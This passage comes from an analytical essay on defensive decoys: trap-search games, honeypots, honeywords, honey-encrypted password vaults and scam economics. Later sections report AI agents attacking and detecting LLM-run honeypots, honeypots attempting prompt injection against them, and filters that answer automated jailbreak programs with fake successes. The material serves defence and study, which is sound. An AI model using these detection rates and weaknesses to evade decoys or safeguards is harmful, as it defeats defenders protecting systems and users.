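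Stopping partway to reconsider doesn't help either. As long as the search continues, the searcher has learned only that it hasn't yet hit a trap, and it could have allowed for that when it chose m.

### How the take shrinks as traps are added

The pattern is easier to see in a continuous version of the game, which Lidbetter and Lin (2024), in *A Booby Trap Game*, apply to examples such as landmines in a field. The attacker chooses a share x of the field and collects x if there are no mines in it. With k mines placed independently at random, the expected take is

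x × (1 − x)^k

With k traps, the attacker's take is largest at x = 1/(k + 1), where it equals k^k/(k + 1)^(k+1) of the total. This maximum is 25% with one trap, about 3.5% with ten and about 0.7% with fifty. When k is large, the maximum is roughly 0.37/k, so doubling the number of traps about halves it.

The box game approaches the same limits as the number of boxes grows. Lidbetter and Lin show that these limits are also upper bounds when the rewards are unequal. They imagine splitting each large reward into many small ones, which can only help the searcher. Their lower bound is the limit reduced by the percentage of the total reward in the k richest boxes. For example, if the ten richest of several thousand files hold 5% of the total value, the searcher can secure at least 95% of the limit for ten traps.

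A fixed number of traps limits the share of real files an intruder can expect to take, but the expected number still grows with the network. If a network grows from 100 files to 1,000 and the company keeps the same ten traps, the intruder's expected haul rises from 3.3 files to about 35. To hold the haul steady, the company has to add traps in proportion to files. If one file in ten is a trap, the intruder does best by opening nine files, for an expected haul of about 3.5 real ones, even in an enormous network.

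An intruder may also have to move between neighbouring places, which helps a defender who has several traps. If the search space is a line or a circle and the attacker must choose a connected piece of it, k traps can limit the attacker's expected gain to 1/(4k) of the total. The best defence is to space the traps evenly from a random starting point. Ten traps then limit the attacker to 2.5%, compared with 3.5% when the piece need not be connected. With one trap the limit is 25% in both cases, because a connected half of the space is as good for the attacker as any other half.

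### If the intruder keeps what it has taken

The rule that a caught searcher loses everything fits a burglar who has to carry the loot out of the building. It does not fit a program that sends each file to its owner as soon as it opens it. Such a program has no reason to stop early if being caught costs it nothing more. It can keep opening boxes until it hits a trap, and each of the n − k prizes has a 1/(k + 1) chance of coming before all the traps. The expected haul is therefore

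(n − k)/(k + 1)

With 10 traps among 100 boxes, this is about 8.2 prizes, roughly two and a half times as many as under the original rule. The company would need about 24 traps to bring the haul back down to 3.

Suppose being caught also costs the intruder a penalty L, and each prize is worth v. With k traps, opening another box pays as long as the remaining prizes are worth more than kL in total. To deter the intruder from opening even the first box, the company needs more than v/L traps per prize, the same ratio as in Pawlick and Zhu's game. If there are 90 files worth $100 each and being caught means losing a foothold worth $200, the company needs more than 45 traps. If the foothold is worth $10, it needs more than 900.

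How much the intruder keeps depends partly on how the company responds to the alarm. If the company changes stolen passwords before the intruder uses them, they become useless. It cannot make a stolen design or a customer's medical history useless in this way. Ten decoys therefore protect a collection of passwords better than an equally valuable collection of documents.

Yao, Lidbetter and Baykal-Gürsoy (2026), in *Quiz Show Games*, study searchers that keep their earlier winnings. Their contestant collects a prize for each correct answer, and the first wrong answer ends the game but may bring a consolation prize. One of their examples is a drone that sends back information from each site until somebody shoots it down, and may learn something at the last site too. If all the prizes are known, the best order follows an index rule that Kadane published in 1969. The contestant should take the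 questions in descending order of

(α_i r_i + (1 − α_i) r'_i) / (1 − α_i)

where α_i is the probability of a correct answer, r_i the main prize and r'_i the consolation prize. Without consolation prizes this is Lidbetter's rule, with the prize in place of the probability of finding the target.

In one version of the game, the consolation prizes are fixed and an opponent decides where to put the main prizes. Yao and colleagues prove that the contestant should begin with the questions that have the largest consolation prizes, if these are large enough, and answer the rest in random order. A wrong answer to one of those first questions loses the contestant comparatively little. For a defender, a consolation prize is anything useful an intruder gets from a decoy, such as a working password left there to make it convincing. It partly compensates the intruder for being caught, so it has the same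 effect as reducing L.

### Why the penalty is often small

These break-even numbers depend on L, and a company has less control over L than over the number of decoys. L may be the cost of a new foothold, the value of a hacking tool that the alarm exposes, or a prison sentence. For an AI agent, it might be shutdown. An intruder who works from another country through stolen accounts may lose little more than an account.

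The price of an identity matters much more than the number of identities the intruder has. If each of A identities costs L to lose, the break-even number is

k = V/L + (A − 1)/2

If the intruder has one identity worth $200, the company needs 50 decoys to protect the $10,000 passwords. If the intruder has eleven such identities, the company needs 55. If the intruder can buy an unlimited number, 100 decoys are enough, because on average it touches half of them, losing an identity each time, before it finds the store. But if identities cost $1 each, the company needs 10,000 decoys against an intruder with one identity and 20,000 against an intruder with an unlimited supply. The formula for the unlimited case is the same as for time-cost decoys, 2V/c, except that c is the price of an identity instead of the cost of an inspection, so an alarm that costs the intruder only a cent is no better than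 a decoy with no alarm.

This gives the company a reason to make access expensive to replace, for example by requiring a physical security key for every new account. Raising the price of an identity from $1 to $200 this way would protect the company as much as using 200 times as many decoys.

A slow response also weakens the alarm. If the program can open s more machines between touching a decoy and losing its access, and every machine apart from the store is a decoy, its chance of success rises from 1/(k + 1) to (s + 1)/(k + 1). A program that opens ten machines a second would get through all 99 decoys in ten seconds, so a guard who takes five minutes to read the message would be too late to stop it.

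Ordinary machines help when the response is delayed, although they had no effect when it was immediate. If the 99 decoys and the store are spread among 9,900 ordinary machines, the program can open only about 1% of the network during the same ten-second delay after the first alarm, and its total chance of success is about 2%. Objects that only take up time can therefore be useful alongside alarm decoys, because they give the company time to react.

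People may also ignore the alarms. Suppose employees touch each of 100 decoys by mistake once every ten years, and a real intruder appears once every two years. The company then gets ten false alarms a year, and about 20 of every 21 incidents are false. Staff may stop checking, or refuse to let an alarm cut off a store that the whole company needs. Each added decoy brings more false alarms, and when staff lose faith in the system, they ignore every decoy, so adding more cannot help.

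L deters only an intruder that believes in it. Reti and colleagues describe an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues, who planted honeytokens among sensitive records such as loan applications. The honeytokens detected misuse well, but student participants who knew about them behaved no differently from the others. Shabtai and colleagues thought this might be because getting caught had no real consequences for the students. With L close to zero, V/L is very large, so the students had little reason to hold back, even though the decoys could still expose them.

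## How lifelike the decoys must be

The break-even numbers so far assume that the searcher cannot tell decoys from real targets. With a recognition rate of r, D decoys protect the target only as well as a smaller number of perfect ones:

effective decoys = D × (1 − r)

To protect the $10,000 passwords, the company needs 50 effective alarm decoys or about two million effective time-cost decoys. It has to deploy that number divided by 1 − r, where r is the fraction of decoys the intruder recognises. If the intruder recognises half, the company has to deploy twice as many. If the intruder recognises 97%, the company has to deploy about 1,700 alarm decoys or 67 million time-cost decoys.

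Making decoys more lifelike helps most when they are easy to recognize. Cutting the recognition rate from 97% to 94% doubles the number of effective decoys, but cutting it from 24% to 21% increases that number by only 4%.

The rate also depends on what the searcher knows. In *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), AI attackers correctly identified 19% of honeypots by default and 97% once told what to look for. The share that went unrecognised fell from 81% to 3%, so a defender would need 27 times as many honeypots to leave the same number unrecognised.

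### Recognising decoys and rejecting real targets

A searcher that wants to avoid decoys has to decide how suspicious a candidate must look to be discarded. Missile defences face the same decision, and Weiner and Rocklin, in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, analyse it with a method from radar engineering. The searcher scores each object by how closely it resembles a real target and discards everything below a threshold. Raising the threshold lets fewer decoys through but discards more real targets, so the searcher can reduce both errors at once only with better evidence.

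Let f be the false-rejection rate, the share of real targets that the searcher discards. If there are R real targets and D decoys, the number of objects left after filtering is (1 − f)R + (1 − r)D. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, uses this sum for the number of objects that a missile defence has to shoot at. An intruder that opens the remaining machines in random order breaks even against alarm decoys at about

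D = (V/L) × (1 − f)/(1 − r)

The last fraction compares how often real targets and decoys pass the filter. A filter that discards 80% of decoys is useless if it also discards 80% of real targets.

Pawlick and Zhu give their attacker a detector that flags 80% of disguised honeypots and 50% of real systems, so real systems go unflagged 2.5 times as often as honeypots. By the formula, the attacker withdraws only when honeypots make up at least about 63% of the network, compared with 41% without the detector. In a network with 50% honeypots, an attacker who would otherwise withdraw attacks when given the detector, and the defender's average payoff per system drops from 0.5 to about −2.

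The attacker's detector can also help the defender. When 60% to 70% of the systems are real, an attacker without a detector attacks everything. With a detector, it avoids suspicious systems, including many real ones, so both sides do better. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, found the same effect in a more general version of the game.

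False rejections matter less when decoys only waste the searcher's time. The searcher can move suspicious machines to the end of its list and return to them if it doesn't find the store elsewhere. With alarm decoys, it will rarely reach those machines, because a decoy that passed the filter will usually have ended the search.

### When some candidates look better than others

Evidence that a machine is a decoy often comes in degrees. For example, its replies may be very slow or only a little slow. An intruder can therefore open the most genuine-looking machine first, which works better than just filtering out suspected decoys.

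To model this, Weiner and Rocklin assume that the scores of real targets and decoys follow two bell curves of equal width. The important quantity is the gap g between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. For a given false-rejection rate, the recognition rate is

r = Φ(g + Φ⁻¹(f))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table shows this rate and the chance that a single real store has the highest score of all, which is the intruder's chance of reaching it past alarm decoys.

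| Gap | Decoys recognised if the searcher discards 5% of real targets | Chance of reaching the store past 99 alarm decoys | Chance past 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 26% | 8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 64% | 32% | 12% |
| 3 | 91% | 68% | 41% |

With a gap of 2, the 99 decoys protect the store about as well as two perfect ones. Using ten times as many decoys cuts the intruder's chance from 32% to 12%, but halving the gap cuts it to 8%. Missile defence shows a similar pattern. Cunningham (1989) modelled this in *Optimal Allocation and Effectiveness of Midcourse Interceptors in a Layered Defense* and found that the quality of discrimination was "by far the strongest determinant of performance".

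The formula D(1 − r) therefore works for a flaw that a decoy either has or doesn't have. With graded evidence, it can greatly overestimate the number of effective decoys. It is safer to estimate the intruder's chance of success, p, and calculate the number as 1/p − 1.

Several small flaws can make a decoy as easy to spot as one large flaw. If clues are independent, the square of their combined gap is the sum of the squares of their separate gaps, so four clues with a gap of 1 each are as useful as one clue with a gap of 2. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (Aggarwal, Du and colleagues, 2021) lists eight features that can distinguish a honeypot from a real machine, such as an outdated operating system, few running programs, empty folders and slow replies. If these were independent and each had a gap of only 1, their combined gap would be about 2.8.

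The gap also depends on how much real machines differ from one another. A decoy that replies a tenth of a second late stands out if all real machines reply equally fast, but not if their reply times vary by a second. Decoys are therefore easier to hide in a network of varied machines.

### Many crude decoys or a few good ones

If one decoy costs κ, then

cost per effective decoy = κ/(1 − r)

Suppose a company can buy a crude decoy for $1, which attackers recognise 97% of the time, or a better one for $10, which they recognise 24% of the time. Each decoy that goes unrecognised then costs an average of about $33 with the crude design and $13 with the better one. To have about 50 unrecognised decoys, the company needs about 1,670 crude decoys for $1,670 or 66 better ones for $660. The better design is worth buying at up to $25 per decoy.

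The crude design also causes more false alarms. If each decoy gets one accidental touch every ten years, 1,670 decoys produce 167 false alarms a year, and 66 produce about seven.

The $1 decoy is ten times better value, though, against an attacker that recognises neither design. A company mainly worried about simple scanning programs may do best with crude decoys, but one protecting something valuable should plan for the most capable attacker it expects.

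### How often AI attackers recognised honeypots

The prices in this example are invented, but the recognition rates come from an experiment. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested honeypots in which a large language model writes the replies. These are meant to solve an old problem that Bridges and colleagues describe. A honeypot that follows fixed rules is safe but easy to recognise, while a real system used as a honeypot is convincing, but an intruder can take it over. A language model can invent plausible replies with no real system behind them.

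Five inexpensive models acted as honeypots, imitating 16 small web applications, including a forum, a shopping cart and a login service. The four AI attackers were a simple agent running on Gemini 3 Flash, the same agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the coding agents Gemini CLI and Claude Code. Each attacker received a description of the application and a goal, such as deleting a database table or changing the administrator's password. It could also stop and report that it had found a honeypot. For comparison, the attackers also tried to break into real versions of the applications, some secure and some vulnerable.

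The attackers sent the language-model honeypots an average of 78.5 requests per attack, compared with 30.7 for simple rule-based ones. They recognised the language-model honeypots as decoys in 24% of attacks and the rule-based ones much more often. Vero and colleagues also tried two ready-made honeypots from the Trapster framework, which isn't built to imitate a particular application. Gemini CLI recognised them 97% and 99% of the time.

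The 24% figure includes recognition at any point in an attack. An attacker that recognises the honeypot after 50 requests has already paid for those requests, and the first one would have set off an alarm if the honeypot had one. For alarm decoys, the relevant recognition rate among these attackers was therefore probably below 24%.

Gemini CLI was not very good at telling honeypots from real applications. With the full description of the application, it reported 33% of the honeypots that ran on Gemini 3 Flash as suspicious, but also 26% of the real applications. By the formula for false rejections, this filter raises the number of decoys needed by only about 10%. The increase may be larger, because Gemini CLI still broke into 86% of the vulnerable applications, so many of its false reports probably concerned secure applications that it couldn't have broken into anyway. If they all did, the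 increase would be about 50%.

The attackers often explained their suspicions by citing replies that broke the application's specification or contradicted earlier replies. They also mentioned delays. The median reply took between 3.3 and 13.7 seconds, depending on the model, while a real web application usually answers in a fraction of a second. Yet the attackers didn't clearly recognise the slower honeypots more often. They also didn't clearly recognise honeypots more often when the model passed fewer of the application's functional tests, although scores ranged from 71% to 97.5%.

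In tests against Gemini CLI, the attacker recognised honeypots more often when they replied faster. The honeypot that ran on Gemini 3 Flash took 2.5 seconds to reply, and the attacker recognised it 38% of the time. A faster model, DiffusionGemma, cut the delay to 0.6 seconds, but recognition rose to 50%. Reusing stored replies cut the delay to 0.2 seconds, and recognition rose to 79%, perhaps because a stored reply doesn't always fit the conversation. For the same number to go unrecognised, a defender would need about three times as many of the fastest honeypots as of the slowest.

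On average, an attacker's model use cost 3.5 times as much as the honeypot's. At that ratio, making an intruder spend $10,000 would cost the defender about $2,900, plus hosting. The defender pays for model use only in honeypots that an attacker opens. But the ratio varied a lot with the models used. When Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the honeypot and Gemini 3 Flash ran the attacker, the honeypot cost more than three times as much as the attack, so making the intruder spend $10,000 would cost the defender about $36,000. Vero and colleagues expect better designs to cost less, since their honeypot reread the whole conversation before every reply.

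They also gave the honeypot instructions that went beyond imitation. One was to try to hijack an AI attacker by putting commands in its replies, a technique called prompt injection. Another was to convince the attacker that nobody could hack the application.

| Instruction to the honeypot | Requests per attack | Recognised | Attacker's cost divided by honeypot's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only imitate the application | 78.5 | 24% | 3.5 |
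| Also try prompt injection | 49.1 | 50% | 4.6 |
| Also convince the attacker to give up | 101.9 | 45% | 3.4 |

The prompt injections often failed and revealed the honeypot. Some models even put them into replies to harmless test requests. Trying to convince the attacker was more useful. It made attacks 30% longer, even though the attackers recognised the honeypot nearly twice as often. This is worthwhile if the honeypot is meant to waste time, but if it has to go unrecognised, the defender needs 38% more honeypots to make up for the extra recognition.

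### Nineteen fake passwords that worked like two

Honeywords are decoy passwords, and they are a good test of how lifelike decoys must be because researchers can compare them with millions of real passwords. Juels and Rivest proposed them in *Honeywords* (2013) to defend against thieves who steal a website's password file. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, but thieves can often recover them by testing guesses on their own computers. With honeywords, the site stores 19 decoys beside each user's real password, and a separate, well-protected server records which of the 20 is real. A thief who has recovered all 20 must still choose one to log in with, and choosing a decoy raises an alarm.

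Juels and Rivest call a method of making honeywords ε-flat if an attacker who guesses has at most an ε chance of picking the real password. With 19 perfect honeywords, ε is 1 in 20. They argue that much worse honeywords could still be useful, because a thief with only a 25% chance of being caught at each account has a 94% chance of being caught at least once in ten accounts.

In *A Security Analysis of Honeywords*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used 104 million leaked passwords to test four of the methods Juels and Rivest suggested. The table's last column converts the success rates into effective honeywords.

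| Attacker | Chance of picking the real password first | Effective honeywords out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell them apart (the ideal) | 5% | 19 |
| Knows which passwords are popular | 29–33% | 2.1–2.4 |
| Uses advanced statistical models of passwords | 34–49% | 1.0–1.9 |
| Also knows the user's personal information | 57–68% | 0.5–0.8 |

These methods create honeywords by randomly replacing all or part of the real password. Suppose John, born in 1981, chooses the password "john1981". The site might store it beside fakes such as "john4702" and "john6315", and anyone who knows John's year of birth can pick the real one. Between 13% and 51% of users, depending on the website, had built their passwords from personal information. Adding more random fakes would barely protect these users, because the real password would still be the only one that matched their personal information.

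The averages may also understate the danger, because Juels and Rivest's attacker can pass instead of guessing. A thief with a million accounts can therefore choose to attack only those where one password clearly stands out.

A better method would learn from real passwords what people tend to choose. *An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword* (2023) examines how well this could work against the strongest theoretically possible attack. Tests with known attacks can make honeywords look safer than they are, because someone may later find a better attack. A measured recognition rate is therefore only a lower bound on how often an attacker could spot the decoys, whether they are honeywords or any other kind.

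The analysis uses total variation, which is the largest value of r − f that any test of a single password can achieve, where r is the share of honeywords the test recognises and f is the share of real passwords it wrongly rejects. If total variation is 0.1, a thief who accepts a 5% false-rejection rate can recognise at most 15% of the honeywords. Even for small-scale password distributions, the models needed to learn from millions of passwords, and often tens of millions, to get below 0.1.

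Thieves may also know a user's passwords on other websites. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* finds that in this case, if users choose their own passwords, no existing method keeps both missed break-ins and false alarms near their ideal rates. A thief can pick out the real password if the honeywords don't resemble the user's other passwords, but if they resemble them too closely, someone who has stolen nothing may hit a honeyword by guessing variations of the user's known passwords. When a password manager generated the password, only honeywords from the same generator were convincing.

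### When one flaw exposes every decoy

Decoys that a company makes from the same template share its flaws. Suppose a company has 100 identical alarm decoys, and there is a 20% chance that an intruder knows a flaw that identifies them. The average recognition rate is 20%, which suggests 80 effective decoys and a success rate of about 1.2% for the intruder. In fact, the intruder either recognises all the decoys or none, so its chance is

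0.2 + 0.8/101 = 20.8%

As with alarms that all fail together, extra copies cannot bring this below 20%. Wilkening makes the same point about missile interceptors.

The company can reduce this risk by using several decoy designs whose flaws are independent. With two designs and 50 decoys of each, the intruder's chance falls to about 5.3%. With five designs and 20 decoys of each, it falls to 1.4%, close to what the simple formula predicts. The total number of decoys and the average recognition rate are the same in all three cases.

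Even small changes to a decoy's design can make it harder to detect. Bridges and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the default welcome messages, files and network services of Cowrie, a popular open-source honeypot, made it much harder to detect. But designs that look different may still share a flaw, for instance because the same language model writes all their replies. The variety among decoys should also match that of the real network. If all the real office computers have the same configuration, a decoy with a different one will attract suspicion.

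Variety matters even more if the intruder can keep searching after being caught. An intruder with an unlimited supply of $200 identities breaks even against 100 decoys only if the decoys are unrelated. Suppose the decoys come in only five designs, and an intruder who touches one can recognise all the others of that design. The intruder then loses at most five identities, worth $1,000, and the search is very profitable.

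### Making real machines look like decoys

A company can also leave a flaw in its decoys and copy it onto the real target. In the earlier example, 90 of the 99 decoys replied with an odd delay, so an intruder could safely discard them. If the company slows the store's replies in the same way, an intruder that discards everything slow will discard the store too. An intruder that works out what the company has done still has a 1 in 91 chance of picking the store from among the 90 slow decoys. Missile designers can likewise make a warhead look like a decoy.

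In *Concealing Cyber-Decoys using Two-Sided Feature Deception Games*, Miah, Gutierrez and colleagues model a defender that can spend resources to change the features of real objects, decoys or both. Changing the real objects may take fewer resources because there are fewer of them. But people have to use the real store, so the company can't make changes that slow it down too much.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested both kinds of disguise on 48 people with some knowledge of cybersecurity. Each participant had an hour to steal files from a simulated network of 20 real machines and 20 honeypots. Participants earned 100 points for each file from a real machine and lost 100 for each file from a honeypot. One group saw typical real machines and typical honeypots. For a second group, the honeypots looked like real machines. For a third, the real machines also looked like honeypots.

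Participants in the second and third groups attacked honeypots more often and stole more files from them than participants in the first group did. The second and third groups did not differ measurably from each other, but they had only 13 and 21 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The disguised honeypots also matched ordinary real machines on all eight features before the second disguise was added, which left little for it to improve.

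The third group's network also had a weakness, because its real machines and honeypots had largely swapped appearances. A participant who noticed could have told them apart by reversing the usual signs. A defender can avoid this by making each sign equally common among decoys and real machines. For example, if 30% of the decoys seem to run an outdated operating system, 30% of the real machines should too, so that an intruder can't use that sign to tell them apart.

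Disguising real machines as honeypots must not make them easier to attack. In the experiment, attacks succeeded 40% of the time on ordinary real machines and 80% of the time on disguised ones, because typical honeypots are easy to break into. A real machine can safely report an old software version as long as it doesn't run one.

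## Making false finds expensive to check

A decoy can also imitate a success. A thief's computer can guess billions of passwords for almost no money, so adding more wrong answers barely slows it down. But if many wrong guesses seem to work, the thief has to find out which guess is right, and that can cost far more than guessing.

Suppose guesses are free, each apparent success costs c to check, and there are D false finds for every real one. The searcher then needs D + 1 checks on average to get a real find worth V, so it breaks even at

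D = V/c − 1

If a real find is worth $10,000 and a check takes $20 of an expert's time, the defender needs 499 false finds for each real one. If a program can do the check for a cent, the defender needs 999,999. The number depends on V/c, as it does for time-cost decoys, but c is now the cost of a check, not a guess. False finds are therefore most useful where guessing is cheap but checking is expensive.

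### Vaults that open with any password

A password manager keeps a user's passwords in an encrypted file, called a vault, that opens with a single master password. The company that runs the password manager usually stores a copy of the vault on its servers, and thieves sometimes steal these copies. *Practically Secure Honey Password Vaults* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the losses from a 2022 breach at the password manager LastPass at $5 million in cryptocurrency. Thieves who have a vault can try master passwords on their own computer, where no website limits the number of attempts. With ordinary encryption, a wrong master password produces an error or gibberish, so the thief's program can detect the right one.

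In *Honey Encryption*, Juels and Ristenpart proposed removing that signal by making a wrong key produce a plausible fake message. To apply this to vaults, the software needs a statistical model of the passwords people choose. It uses the model to assign every possible vault a share of a huge set of numbers, with larger shares for more likely vaults. To store the real vault, the software picks a random number from that vault's share and encrypts it. Decrypting the file with a wrong master password produces some other number, which belongs to some other plausible vault. If the model assigns a 1% probability to "123456" as an email password, about 1% of wrong master passwords will open a vault with that email password.

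A thief who tries 100,000 master passwords now gets up to 100,000 believable vaults and has to log in to websites to test them. Most popular websites limit failed logins.

An earlier system called Kamouflage stored a fixed number of decoy vaults beside the real one, each with its own master password. Chatterjee, Bonneau and colleagues, in *Cracking-Resistant Password Vaults using Natural Language Encoders*, found that these decoys made the thief's work easier. Kamouflage gave every decoy master password the same pattern as the real one, such as eight letters, a symbol and three digits. A thief who cracked any decoy learned the pattern and could skip all master passwords that didn't fit it.

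In tests on passwords leaked from the social network Myspace, cracking an ordinary vault took 5.7 million guesses on average. The average fell to 2.6 million with 1,000 vaults in the file and 1.4 million with 10,000. With 10,000 vaults, the thief needed 108 online logins instead of the expected total of about 5,000. When Chatterjee and colleagues made the decoy master passwords more lifelike, the thief needed more logins but far fewer guesses, because common passwords are quick to crack and each one cracked reveals the pattern.

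Honey encryption avoids this flaw because it stores only one encrypted file and creates a decoy whenever someone tries a wrong key. The defender gets as many decoys as there are wrong keys without storing any of them, and only has to make them lifelike.

### How well attackers can spot the real vault

Chatterjee and colleagues tested single decoy passwords with a simple machine-learning program. It correctly labelled 57% to 70% of passwords as real or fake, depending on the source of the real ones, compared with 50% for random guessing. For years, researchers studying whole vaults had only 276 leaked examples. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Incrementally Updateable Honey Password Vaults*, estimated that their improved decoys would force an attacker to make 2.8 to 7.5 times as many online checks.

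The 2025 study had much more data. It combined leaked passwords into nearly 64 million vaults and trained better decoys and better attacks on them. The table shows how well its strongest attack did against three designs. The second column is the chance that the attack rates a real vault as more genuine than a decoy. The third is calculated from the second and would be about 500 if the decoys were perfect. The last two columns give the average number of accounts cracked per vault in 1,000 login attempts.

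| Decoy design | Real vault rated above a decoy | Average rank of the real vault among 1,000 | Accounts cracked | Accounts cracked with ten fake accounts in the vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 96% | 43 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 2021 | 84% | 163 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 2025 | 64% | 357 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The newest decoys are much harder to recognise than those from 2016, but they reduce the number of cracked accounts by only a third. Many users choose common master passwords, and the attacker first tests the vaults that those passwords open. An attacker that ignored the vaults' contents and ranked them only by the popularity of the master password cracked 0.50 accounts against the 2025 design, almost as many as the strongest attack. When Cheng and colleagues assumed that nobody used the 10,000 most popular master passwords, the strongest attack cracked 0.27 accounts.

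The fake accounts in the last column are alarm decoys. The user registers them on real websites and never logs in, so any attempt to use one is a warning to change every password. The figures are for an attacker who can recognise half of the real accounts as real, for example because the website doesn't report logins to its users. If the attacker could recognise none of them, the number for the 2025 design would fall to 0.017. Even when the attacker can recognise half, the 2016 design with ten fake accounts protects users better than the 2025 design without them.

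A single website that allows unlimited logins can undo much of this protection, because the thief can test every vault there and then use the right one elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving such websites random passwords and leaving them out of the honey-encrypted part of the vault. The thief gets those accounts immediately but can't use them to check the others. This reduced the number of accounts cracked under the 2025 design from 0.51 to 0.31 when there were no fake accounts.

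A thief can also use other information to rule out decoys without extra effort. If the thief knows one of the user's passwords from another breach, any vault without it must be a decoy. Jaeger, Ristenpart and Tang (2016), in *Honey Encryption Beyond Message Recovery Security*, proved more generally that an attacker with unlimited computing power can always recover the message if they also have a few encryptions whose contents they already know.

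### Why scammers worry about false positives

Checking can also be expensive because it takes human labour. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) analyses this for emails that promise a share of a fortune in return for an advance payment. Sending a million of them costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies needs a long personal correspondence. Most of those who reply are false positives for the scammer, because they realise at some point that it is a scam.

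Let d be the share of targets who would pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't pay. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

d > C/(G + C)

If 1% of targets would pay, a success has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

For example, suppose 500 people reply to a scammer, ten of them pay a net $2,000 each, and each of the other 490 conversations costs $20. The scammer makes $10,200. If volunteers send 510 fake replies that look like the others, answering them costs the scammer all of that profit. Scam-baiters already waste scammers' time this way, though mostly for fun.

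The scammer can respond by scoring the targets and pursuing only those above a threshold, as in missile defence. In Herley's model, the best threshold rises as real targets become rarer, so the scammer has to give up a larger share of them. Suppose the scores rank a real target above a false one 90% of the time, and the gain from a success is nine times the cost of a failure. The scammer should then pursue 82% of the real targets if 10% of all targets are real, but only 34% if 1% are.

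The effect is much stronger when real targets are very rare. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is 100 times the cost, and reducing the share of real targets from one in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about 1,000-fold. Herley uses figures like this to argue for planting false targets, but they overstate the effect of planting because a factor of ten comes from there being a tenth as many people to rob. If decoys make real targets ten times rarer without changing their number, the number of victims still falls about 100-fold.

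Herley uses this to explain why scammers say they are from Nigeria, even though the country's name has become almost synonymous with the scam. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. A more believable story would attract more victims, but also many more people who reply and then drop out before paying. Sceptical people ignore a ridiculous story, so the scammer spends no effort on them. The explanation is plausible, but Herley did not compare the earnings of different emails, so it rests mainly on the model.

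False targets can deter an attacker who has little money even when the attack is profitable on average. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker has a 37% chance of making 1,000 attempts without success. If each attempt costs $20, the attacker then loses $20,000 and can't easily tell whether it has been unlucky or has misjudged the opportunity. It also has few examples of real targets to learn from.

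All of these results depend on C, the cost of a failure. If a scammer could cut C from $20 to 20 cents by handing the correspondence to a language model, the break-even number in the example above would rise from 100 false replies per victim to 10,000.

### When an automated attacker can afford only a few checks

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, apply similar reasoning to programs that try to make an AI system break its safety rules. Such a program sends the system many requests, and a second model, the judge, flags the replies that look like successes. The attacker then checks up to K of the flagged replies, often by hand, because a reply can sound helpful without containing anything that works.

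The usual defence is a filter that replaces harmful replies with refusals. Refusals are easy for the judge to recognise, so the attacker wastes no checks on them. In the worst case for the defender, every request would produce a harmful reply without the filter, and the judge recognises every harmful reply that gets through. If the filter misses a share m of harmful replies, and the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success in N attempts is

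1 − (1 − m)^N

A filter that misses 1% gives the attacker a 63% chance after 100 attempts and near certainty after 1,000.

Soosahabi and Namsani suggest replacing the refusals with harmless replies that look like successes. The judge flags many of these too, so the attacker has to spend checks on them. If a share η of the flagged replies are real successes, then

chance of success ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^K

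With five checks, the attacker's chance of success is at most about 97% if half of the flagged replies are real, and at most about 5% if one in 100 is (η = 0.01). At η = 0.01, the attacker needs at least 69 checks for an even chance of success. Sending more requests doesn't raise these limits, because it adds real and false successes in the same proportion.

The value of η depends on the filter and the judge. In the same worst case, but with a judge that makes mistakes,

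η = m(1 − f) / [m(1 − f) + (1 − m)(1 − r)]

where r is the judge's recognition rate for misleading replies and f is its false-rejection rate for real successes. A stricter judge usually raises both. Soosahabi and Namsani measured both rates for a panel of six judges on replies to 500 prohibited requests. The table shows the results for the most lenient and the strictest voting rules they tried, and the resulting limits for an attacker with five checks.

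| Voting rule | Misleading replies recognised | Real successes rejected | Highest chance of success if the filter misses 1% | If the filter misses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 29% | 3% | 7% | 29% |
| Strict | 92% | 18% | 39% | 88% |

The defence is therefore much weaker against an attacker with a good judge. A better filter helps the defence by letting through fewer real successes and replacing more of them with false ones. The strict panel's error rate may be an underestimate, though, because the harmful replies in this test were direct and easy to recognise.

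### Tests of misleading replies against refusals

Soosahabi and Namsani also ran three published attack programs against two AI models protected by a filter. Each program had 50 prohibited tasks to attempt on each model. The filter replaced harmful replies with refusals in one condition and with misleading replies in the other. Each misleading reply had a friendly opening, a harmless passage made from the shuffled words of the request, and a follow-up question. The table combines the results for the two models.

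| Attack program | Successes claimed against refusals | Of these, real | Successes claimed against misleading replies | Of these, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 45 of 100 | 20 | 96 of 100 | 1 |
| PAIR | 20 of 100 | 10 | 90 of 100 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 19 of 100 | 11 | 31 of 100 | 0 |

Misleading replies reduced the number of real successes from 41 to one, while claimed successes rose from 84 to 217. Part of the effect arose because the attack programs stopped at the first apparent success. GPTFuzz reached that point after about seven attempts on average, whereas it ran for about 36 against refusals. An attacker that checked each find and resumed the search after a false one would probably do better.

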